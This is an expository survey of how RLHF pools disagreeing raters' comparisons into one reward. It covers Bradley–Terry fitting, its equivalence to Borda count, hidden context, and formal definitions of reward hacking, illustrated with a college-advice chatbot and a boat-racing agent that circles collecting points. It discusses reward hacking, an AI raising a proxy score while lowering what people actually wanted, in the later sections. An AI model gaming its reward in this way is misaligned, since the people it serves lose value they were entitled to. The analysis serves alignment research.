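# Rater disagreement and hidden context as a set of true rewards

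## Reward models, raters and the missing true reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the judgments of people, called raters, about its responses. A developer shows raters different responses to the same request, trains a second model to predict which response they will choose, and adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on those predictions. In mathematics and programming, developers can now often replace the raters with a program that checks the answer. No such program can check whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so developers still use human judgments for much of what an assistant does.

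Developers usually pool these judgments into one dataset and derive a single score from it. But raters often disagree, so a higher score can mean better responses for some of them and worse responses for others. Reward hacking is training that raises a score while lowering what the score stood for, and standard accounts assume that it stood for one thing. An alternative proposal is to judge the result against each rater's own preferences.

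### From comparisons to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the pipeline that much later work adopted. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

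For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had raters write to an assistant, compare two replies and pick one to continue the conversation with. For one dataset, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers dropped comparisons marked with the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

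The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The Bradley–Terry model connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A. Suppose A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Training starts from the choices and searches for the rewards that make them most probable. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only the difference between rewards affects the predicted choices, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same predictions as rewards of 2 and 1.

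This calculation doesn't depend on who made which choice. It gives a difference of about 1 whether each of 100 raters has a 73% chance of picking A, or 73 of them would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B.

The last stage changes the policy, the rule by which the language model gives each possible response a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference policy)

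The reference policy is the model before reward training, usually one already fine-tuned on written answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average over the responses the new policy produces. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. For a response whose probability has risen from 1% to 10%, the logarithm is 2.3, and τ sets how much reward is subtracted for that. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores high.

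Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores on average. But both halves came from the same pool of raters, so the gap reflects errors in learning the pool's judgments. It would not show how any one rater's judgments differ from the pool's.

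### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is what training maximizes, and the true reward is the standard by which somebody judges the result. Amodei and Clark described a case in 2016 in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled in place collecting points instead of trying to win. Points were the proxy reward and winning was the true reward, and anyone watching could tell them apart. In formal work, such a pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

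For a chat assistant, nobody can write down the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of badly specified goals, defines it as the designer's preferences over outcomes and calls it "too complex to codify exactly". That is surely right, but complexity is only part of the difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to judge answers to prompts that other people had written, and acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the writer wanted. They stopped asking contractors whether a response was potentially harmful because that required too much speculation about how the response would eventually be used. They also deliberately used different standards for training and evaluation, putting helpfulness to the user first in the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since those were what they "really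 care about".

Bai and colleagues declined to define their terms at all and let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

It is also unclear whose standard the true reward would be. Ouyang and colleagues name the contractors, the researchers who wrote the instructions, the customers who sent the prompts and the customers' own users. These groups can want different things. For example, a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on a platform, while those people may not want to. The team concluded that no training could align a system with everyone's preferences at once. A longer and more careful specification would not remove that problem.

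### How often raters agree

The contractors who supplied training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Agreement of 72.6% could mean that the raters split roughly 84 to 16 on every comparison, or that they were unanimous on 45% of the comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. No one could tell from the training data which was the case, because a single contractor had judged most of the comparisons.

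Other early figures are in the same range. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between raters in its training data. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and about 80% of the easiest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used choices among four responses, where guessing gives 25%, and its authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The figure of about 63% from Bai and colleagues measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters, not how often the raters agreed with each other.

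Recent datasets can show much higher agreement between raters, but a good part of it comes from filtering the ratings. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA gathered three to five ratings for each of more than 40,000 samples and report a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They computed it after keeping only the three ratings closest to one another and removing samples on which those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial ratings to 0.706 after quality controls, which also included keeping the three raters who agreed most out of up to five.

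The preferences raters can express also depend on which responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose among responses selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, a set contained no response expressing traditional values, or none expressing what the World Values Survey literature calls survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. A grieving person who wants a religious answer but sees four secular ones cannot express that preference. Agreement among raters on such a set is therefore weak evidence that they want the same thing.

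Zhang and colleagues released a dataset to make disagreement easier to study. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, with at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Anthropic's 2022 data and PRISM, an international dataset from 2024, have one rater per prompt.

### Disagreement as error and as information

One statistical tradition treats disagreement as error. In 1979, Dawid and Skene considered cases where several clinicians had assessed the same patient and reached different results. They assumed that each patient had one true condition and that each clinician had characteristic error rates, and they estimated the conditions and error rates together. Applied to RLHF, the same assumption means that one response is better and that a rater who picks the other has made a mistake. The remedies are then to add raters, take majority votes and remove unreliable raters.

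Some evidence fits this view well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed a comparison with each other reached about 95%. People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice only 68.0% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that each rater in PRISM gave to pairs of similar prompts and responses, and counted the rater as inconsistent on a pair if the scores differed by 15 points or more. The median rater was inconsistent on over half of these pairs, though the prompts were not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified.

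Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement can carry information about what people are judging, and others have since built a literature on "human label variation". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the sources of disagreement in preference data into ten categories. Most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the response. If a request has two sensible interpretations, adding raters will not settle which answer is correct.

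*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The year 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 is right for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked responses as acceptable or not, three people to a prompt, and 79% of 107 prompts had at least two responses that a majority accepted. That percentage is weak evidence, because participants accepted about 65% of responses (625 of 963), and independent random marks at that rate would produce two or more majority-accepted responses on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence, because participants gave coherent local and practical grounds for responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

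Rater disagreement in any large dataset probably contains both error and information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems, and notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests either an overly subjective task or raters who missed something important, and they filter out the sample in both cases. Distinguishing error from information requires further evidence, such as repeat ratings from the same raters.

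### Hidden context and candidate true rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) puts all these sources of disagreement into one formal model. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgment but does not reach the reward model. The value of a response is u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. For a fixed z, the response with the higher value wins the comparison, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The reward model gets only the average of these results over z, which is the share of contexts in which one response beats the other.

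The context z can be the identity of the rater, when different people want different things, or the objective the rater had in mind. For example, a developer who merges Anthropic's two datasets loses track of whether a given choice concerned helpfulness or harm. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.00% of the time when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone, but 61.65% when they gave one overall verdict. Part of the extra disagreement was presumably about how much weight to give each objective.

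Third, z can be a fact that the rater knows but that is missing from the reward model's input, such as the date of the comparison. Finally, z can be noise, meaning that the rater has a settled value for each response and a random error shifts it at the moment of choice.

This breadth suits the mathematics, but it means that z may stand for something lasting, such as a person's religion, or something temporary, such as a headache. The proposal is to fix z at one value and treat the resulting function u(·, z) as a candidate true reward, the reward function of one rater or one hidden context. The pooled reward, the single score that the reward model learns from everyone's comparisons, is then a proxy for all the candidates. For any policy change that raises the pooled reward, we can ask which candidates' expected rewards fall and how many people hold those candidates. The answer means little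 if the contexts are temporary states like headaches, so the proposal also needs a rule for which contexts to include.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier work on uncertain rewards, assumes a single designer with one true reward, which she has written down imperfectly. The robot treats the written reward as evidence, infers a probability distribution over what she may have meant, and avoids situations in which the possible meanings diverge. At most one candidate reward is what she meant, and the probabilities measure the robot's uncertainty about which, so better evidence would narrow the distribution toward a single reward. In a population of raters, the corresponding numbers are shares of people or contexts, and several candidates can be correct at once, each for the people who hold it. Better evidence about a divided population would only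 make the estimates of those shares more accurate.

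## A college-advice chatbot: how pooled comparisons become one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with an imaginary company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company trains the assistant on its customers' judgments, including comparisons between a response that mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, and one that doesn't. Most of the customers who make this comparison come from high-income families and have no use for the grant, so they prefer the response without it, and training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This saves high-income students a little reading, but low-income students lose information they rely on to see how they could afford college.

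Every rater in this example reports an honest and stable preference. Adding raters from the same customer base or removing careless ones would not change the outcome.

### The example in numbers

The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income but puts no figures on what the information is worth to them. Suppose that leaving the grant out has a utility of 0 for everyone, and that mentioning it has a utility of −1 for a high-income student and 10 for a low-income student. The expected utility of a response is its average over the hidden contexts, here the two income groups. For mentioning the grant, it is

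0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

so students do better on average when the assistant mentions it. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, and the Bradley–Terry model turns an 80–20 split into a reward difference of log(80/20), or about 1.39, in favor of omission. The low-income students' gain of 10 appears nowhere in that calculation. A gain of 1,000 would produce the same reward difference.

Suppose also that the reference policy mentions the grant in half of its responses. Under the KL penalty, the best new policy multiplies each response's old probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new policy mentions the grant 20% of the time at τ = 1 and about 6% of the time at τ = 0.5. At τ = 1, a low-income student's expected utility falls from 5 to 2, and a high-income student's rises from −0.5 to −0.2. The average over all students falls from 0.6 to 0.24. The losing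 share, which is the fraction of raters whose own expected reward falls when the policy changes, is 20%.

With income as an input, the reward model could learn to score the same response differently for the two groups.

### Why the pooled reward follows Borda count

With two responses, the pooled reward favors whichever wins more comparisons, but with three or more it can go against the majority's preference.

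Let p(a, b) be the share of hidden contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting half as before. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate:

BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all responses b in the set

The set includes a itself, which ties with itself and contributes ½, but this doesn't affect the order. The name Borda count comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, so r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

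The proof looks at the rewards that fit the data best. At that point a small change to r(a) no longer improves the fit, so the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(a) is zero. Written out, this first-order condition is

Σ over c of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term is the rate at which the fitted rewards predict that a will beat c, and the second is the rate at which a actually beats c. The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, but for each response the errors must cancel. Its predicted average win rate therefore equals its observed average win rate, which is how Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state the result.

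Because the predicted and observed averages are equal, the fitted rewards and the Borda counts give the same ranking. If r(a) is greater than r(b), the fitted rewards predict that a will do better than b against every opponent, so a has the higher predicted average and therefore the higher Borda count. Likewise, equal rewards mean equal Borda counts. Both papers add a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee that a best fit exists. The penalty adds a term that also grows with r(a), so the argument still works.

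The theorem has three main assumptions. There are unlimited comparisons, so observed win rates equal the true shares. Every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. The reward function is unrestricted, so training can give each response any score without affecting the others.

Real training data don't exactly meet any of these conditions. Developers usually compare responses to the same prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues note that a freshly generated response may appear in only one comparison. The reward model then has to estimate that response's win rate from comparisons of similar responses. Reward training is therefore best seen as approximating Borda count when data are plentiful and the model is flexible.

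### A majority favorite that comes second

A three-response example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the pooled ranking can depart from both expected utility and majority opinion.

| Share of contexts | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

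A has the highest expected utility, and it beats B in 60% of contexts and C in 60%. But the pooled reward is highest for B, because B beats C in 90% of contexts, which more than makes up for its loss to A.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these win rates gives rewards of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 46% |
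| A beats C | 60% | 74% |
| B beats C | 90% | 76% |

Each prediction is off by about 14 percentage points, and the prediction for A against B is on the wrong side of 50%. But the average win rates match, as the first-order condition requires. In both columns, A wins 60% of the time on average, B wins 65% and C wins 25%, not counting self-comparisons.

If an assistant switched from A to B, the pooled reward would rise, but utility would fall from 10 to 3 for 60% of raters. In the Pell Grant example, a majority gained slightly at the expense of a minority, whereas here the majority loses.

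Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, propose that when some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward should produce that ranking. In the example, that ranking is A, B, C, and Borda count does not produce it. The failure comes from the rule rather than the data, because the same win rates would put A first under Copeland's rule, which scores a response by how many others it beats by majority.

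But majorities don't always form a ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a case in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of the comparisons. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B would produce these results. To match these results, each response would need a reward log 2 higher than the next one around the loop, which is impossible. All three responses have the same average win rate, so the pooled reward gives them equal scores. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell this population from one in which everyone was indifferent.

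Dong and colleagues add that a reward model scores a learned representation of each response, so responses with the same representation get the same score. A more detailed representation separates more responses and so loses less information, but it can also expose more of these loops.

### When the ranking matches expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which pooling works well. Write the utility of a response as its average plus a deviation, or residual, that depends on the hidden context:

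u(a, z) = ū(a) + ε(a)

The pooled reward ranks responses by expected utility if the residuals of different responses are independent, have the same distribution, and can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose a has higher expected utility than b. Their residuals have the same distribution, so a is at least as likely as b to beat any third response, and a wins more than half of its direct comparisons with b. This gives a the higher Borda count.

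This condition fits raters who share a settled view of each response and make random slips, but it fits lasting differences between people much less well. In the Pell Grant example, the residual for mentioning the grant is 8.8 for low-income students and −2.2 for high-income students, while the residual for leaving it out is always 0. Independence is also doubtful, since someone who dislikes long responses will tend to mark all of them down. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so pooling may still work without it, but it mainly supports pooling when raters disagree because of error.

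The paper also shows that a response's Borda count is its percentile among all the responses for each rater, averaged over raters. A low-income student's utility of 10 and a high-income student's utility of only 1 for omission both become "first of two". If each rater's utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in expected utility.

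This isn't always a defect. The paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Expected utility also requires a common scale for weighing one student's 10 against another's −1, which the illustration above assumed without justification. Counting the raters who lose doesn't require a common scale, because it compares each person's expected reward only with their own reward before the change, but it treats a loss of 0.3 the same as a loss of 3.

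### What comparisons cannot reveal

A developer who wanted to maximize expected utility could not do so by using a better algorithm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses and two equally common contexts. Response A is always worth 0. In one possible population, B is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both populations pick B half the time, so even unlimited comparison data could not distinguish them. Any deterministic algorithm must therefore give the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one. This also applies to methods that learn a distribution of rewards from comparisons.

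The Pell Grant example has the same problem. If the information were worth 3 to a low-income student instead of 10, the expected utility of mentioning it would be −0.2, and leaving it out would be better on average. Every student would still make the same choice, so the company cannot learn from its comparisons whether leaving out the grant information lowers average utility.

Real people are less consistent than these raters. They waver when they like two responses almost equally, so the reliability of their choices might show how much they care. Procaccia and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each rater follows a separate Bradley–Terry model, and they still find that the average reward can be impossible to recover.

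The proof compares two populations that both pick A one-third of the time. In the first, everyone gives B a reward of log 2, or 0.69, relative to A. In the second, half the raters give B a very high reward, such as 6.91, and the other half give it a slightly negative one, such as −0.69. With these rewards, the first half almost never pick A and the second half pick it two-thirds of the time, which again averages one-third. B's average reward is now 3.11, and raising the first half's reward further can make that average arbitrarily large. The result concerns pooled data on two responses, and the paper notes that comparisons of enough different responses can make a mixture of raters identifiable.

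The difficulty comes from asking raters for comparisons. If they could report their utilities as numbers, least-squares regression would converge to expected utility, but the developer would then depend on raters using the scale the same way.

### Agreement survives pooling

Pooling preserves unanimous preferences. Suppose every rater prefers a to b. Any rater who prefers b to some third response c must also prefer a to c, so a's win rate against c is at least as high as b's. Since a also wins every direct comparison with b, a has a higher Borda count and therefore a higher pooled reward.

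Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, apply this argument to safety. They consider raters who want a simulated robot to do different things but all subtract the same penalty K for an unsafe action. If a run has L steps and a rater's personal reward for each step is at most m in absolute value, the rater's total personal rewards for two runs can differ by at most 2Lm. When K is larger than 2Lm, every rater prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and the pooled reward ranks the safe runs higher.

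In tests with simulated raters, those with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward scored safe runs higher than unsafe ones, but it also overrated runs that suited the majority's goal. All the simulated raters shared a safety rule by design, so the tests provide little evidence about whether human raters would agree. In the *Safe RLHF* data, raters who judged safety alone agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

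Lin and Brown also prove that a group whose members all rank n responses the same way determines the entire pooled ranking if it supplies more than (n − 1)/n of the data. A smaller share is sometimes enough. The threshold is 50% for two responses, 75% for four and 90% for ten. If high-income students make up 80% of users and all rank four responses the same way, the pooled ranking will match theirs, whatever the low-income students prefer.

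If the reward function is restricted, the one fitted to raters' comparisons can contradict even a preference that every rater shares. Ge and colleagues prove this for linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a single rater. To put numbers on their example, suppose A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01), and the rater weights the features by 0.5 and 1. Her scores are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.005 for C, so she slightly prefers C to B.

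If the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and gives C a score of about −0.01, below B's. This happens because both comparisons with A depend almost entirely on that feature, whereas B and C are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. With several raters, an explicit limit on the weights is unnecessary. When raters disagree about a pair, any large reward difference fits some of their choices badly, which keeps the weights small in much the same way.

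Hollender and Kraiczy find similar failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also show that, under further assumptions, linear rewards can respect unanimity when the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. The failures occur in datasets built for the proofs, so they don't show how often large reward models overrule unanimous raters.

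### The ranking depends on which responses compete

A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. We can add four longer responses, which discuss only smaller aid programs, to the two in the Pell Grant example. Suppose low-income students rank the short Pell Grant response first, the four long responses next and the response without aid information last. Suppose high-income students rank the response without aid information first, the short Pell Grant response second and the long responses last.

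Against the other five responses, the Pell Grant response now wins 84% of the time on average, and the response without aid information wins 80%. The pooled reward has switched to favoring the Pell Grant response, although students' preferences haven't changed and 80% would still rather not hear about the grant. Whoever selects the responses for comparison can therefore change which group's preference the pooled reward follows, perhaps without knowing it.

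Adding an exact copy of one response to the dataset can change which response scores highest. Procaccia and colleagues describe a population in which A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. Adding up each response's win rates, with 0.5 for a response against itself, gives 1.59 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.41 for C, so A comes first. If the dataset also contains a copy of C, B comes first with 2.14 to A's 2.04, because the copy adds 0.64 to B's total and only 0.45 to A's.

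The researchers then tested near-copies in a small experiment. They had the language model gpt-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave the highest average score to descriptions featuring romance. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, those featuring art scored highest. One prompt with simulated raters cannot show how common this is, and the researchers don't claim it does. But developers often use language models to generate the responses that raters compare, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues found that such responses can cover a narrow range of values.

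Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies split one weight. They prove that this makes the learned reward robust to near-copies, and in the Paris experiment the scores barely changed. The developer still has to decide what counts as a possible response and how to measure closeness.

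The method does not favor minorities either. If the four long responses about financial aid were near-copies, it would count them roughly as one. The response without aid information would then rank first again, with an average win rate of 80%, compared with 60% for the Pell Grant response.

### Why raters might misreport

A response's score depends on which responses it is compared with, so raters can help their favorite by lying about how they rank its rivals. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a known weakness of Borda count in voting theory. In the set of six responses, high-income students honestly rank the Pell Grant response second. A student who instead ranks it last, below the four long responses, removes four of its wins. If slightly more than 5% of all raters did this, the Pell Grant response's average win rate would fall below 80%, and the response without aid information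 would come first again.

Raters can benefit from this only if they have a rough idea of how others will answer and enough of them act together. A contractor who judges randomly chosen pairs has little reason to try. Customers who rate an assistant they use themselves have more to gain, and an organized group could misreport deliberately. The developer sees only the reported choices, so any candidate true reward estimated from them would also be false. It would describe students who would rather read a long answer about aid programs they don't need than a short mention of the Pell Grant.

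## Small groups of raters: when a higher score counts as reward hacking

When the college-advice chatbot stopped mentioning Pell Grants, its pooled reward rose, but one student in five was worse off. It isn't obvious that this was reward hacking, since training gave most raters what they asked for. The racing boat that drove in circles to collect points is a clearer case because nobody wanted it to do that. Researchers wrote their formal definitions with cases like the boat in mind, and Liu and colleagues still define hacking relative to a single unknown utility. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a model hacks if it gains proxy reward in a way "the principal would not endorse". When there are several raters, they may disagree about what they would endorse.

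### The strict definition

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the first reward and lowers the second. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

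The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen never conflicts with the owner's reward. A proxy that counts only the attic does conflict with the owner's reward, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

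The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. Suppose instead that the robot cleans the attic and kitchen on 60% of days and does nothing on the rest. Its expected reward is 0.6 under the proxy and 1.2 under the owner's reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 1 and the owner's reward falls from 1.2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a switch almost always exists. They call a reward trivial if every policy earns the same amount of it. If all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are allowed, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order.

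For a language model answering a single prompt, the proof is short. A policy is a list of probabilities, and its expected reward is the sum of each response's probability times its reward. Subtract from each reward function its average over the responses, which doesn't affect how it ranks policies, and write the results as vectors u and v. A change of policy is a vector d whose entries add up to zero, and it changes the two expected rewards by u·d and v·d. Now choose

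d = u/|u| − v/|v|

If θ is the angle between u and v, then u·d = |u|(1 − cos θ) and v·d = −|v|(1 − cos θ). Unless u and v point in the same direction, moving along d raises the first reward and lowers the second. A small step along d from a policy that gives every response the same probability leads to another valid policy, so the rewards are hackable. If u and v point in the same direction, one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both rank all policies the same way.

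Skalse and colleagues also prove the result for tasks with many steps. It still holds when only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones are considered, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

### Disagreement makes every proxy hackable

Suppose two raters have non-trivial rewards that rank policies differently. A non-trivial proxy that was unhackable for both would have to rank policies exactly as each of them does, which is impossible. Every non-trivial proxy is therefore hackable for at least one of them, so more data or a different voting rule would not help.

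Two raters can rank policies differently even if they give the same answer to every comparison. Suppose both prefer response A to B and B to C, but one values the responses at 10, 9 and 0 and the other at 10, 1 and 0. A policy that flips a coin between A and C is worth 5 on average to both raters, so the first prefers a policy that always gives B, while the second prefers the coin flip.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that for any one true reward function and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some non-trivial proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward and is still unhackable. It can do this by giving equal scores to policies that the true reward does not rank equally.

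But with two raters there may be no such proxy. Suppose one ranks the responses A, B, C and the other B, C, A, and consider only the three policies that always give the same response. The raters disagree about A and B, and about A and C, so the proxy must give A the same score as B and the same score as C. B and C then have equal scores too, although both raters prefer B, so the only proxy left is the trivial one that scores all three responses the same.

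Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts behavior with high true reward and low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. Another drawback is that nearly any disagreement in a population of raters satisfies the definition. To separate serious cases from ordinary ones, we have to check who loses from a particular change of policy.

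### Two changes of policy

For a change from π to π′ in a group of n raters,

losing share = (number of raters i with Jᵢ(π′) < Jᵢ(π)) / n

where Jᵢ is the expected reward of rater i. Raters whose expected reward stays the same do not count as losers. Under the strict definition, it is enough that some change raises the proxy reward and has a losing share above zero.

The next two examples are illustrations made up for this purpose and do not come from any of the papers.

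**Five raters.** Three raters rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, and B always beats C. With self-comparisons counted as ties, as before, the Borda counts are

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.63
- C: (0.4 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30

The pooled reward ranks responses by Borda count, so it rises if the assistant switches from always giving A to always giving B. Three of the five raters prefer A, so the switch makes 60% of the raters worse off.

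There is still a reasonable case for B, because two raters put A last and nobody puts B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those with stronger but narrower support. It also notes that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training the reward model, which in effect applies Copeland's rule and would put A first here. Switching from B to A would then raise the proxy reward, but two of the five raters would be worse off.

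**Two raters.** Two people value four responses as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| **Borda count** | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Suppose the assistant gives B half the time and C half the time, so that each rater gets 5 on average. If it switches to always giving A, the pooled reward rises by about 0.53 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but both raters drop to 1, so the losing share is 100%.

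A comes first only because the data include D. Without D, the other three responses would tie, each winning half its comparisons. Both raters slightly prefer A to D, which is enough to put A ahead of each rater's favorite. This is an extreme case of a classic criticism of Borda count, mentioned by Halpern and colleagues, that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

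*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that pooled rewards are especially open to hacking because averaging inconsistent judgments creates artifacts that a model can exploit. That may well happen, but the two raters lose even without such an artifact. The reward model has learned their comparisons as well as a single score allows. Those comparisons show that each rater ranks A second, but not that A is a distant second. If A were worth 6 to both raters, every comparison would have the same result, and the same switch would benefit both.

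A pooled Bradley–Terry reward model can distinguish full agreement between raters from an even split, because agreement produces a large reward difference and an even split produces none. The paper's claim that a pooled reward model cannot do this is therefore too strong, although a Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish an even split from general indifference.

The two raters can suffer the same loss without any randomness. Suppose users send two kinds of request equally often, the values in the table apply to both, and the assistant answers one kind with B and the other with C. Replacing B with A on the first kind lowers rater 1's score by nine points and raises rater 2's by one. Replacing C with A on the second kind does the reverse. Each replacement looks like a compromise because one rater gains and the other loses, but together they lower both raters' average scores from 5 to 1. A developer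 who checked each kind of request separately would miss this shared loss.

### Comparing with the reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the strict definition rules out nearly every proxy. They also want to exclude reward functions that were never sensible proxies. For example, training on the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, but they doubt anyone should call this hacking.

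Under their definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the behavior of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

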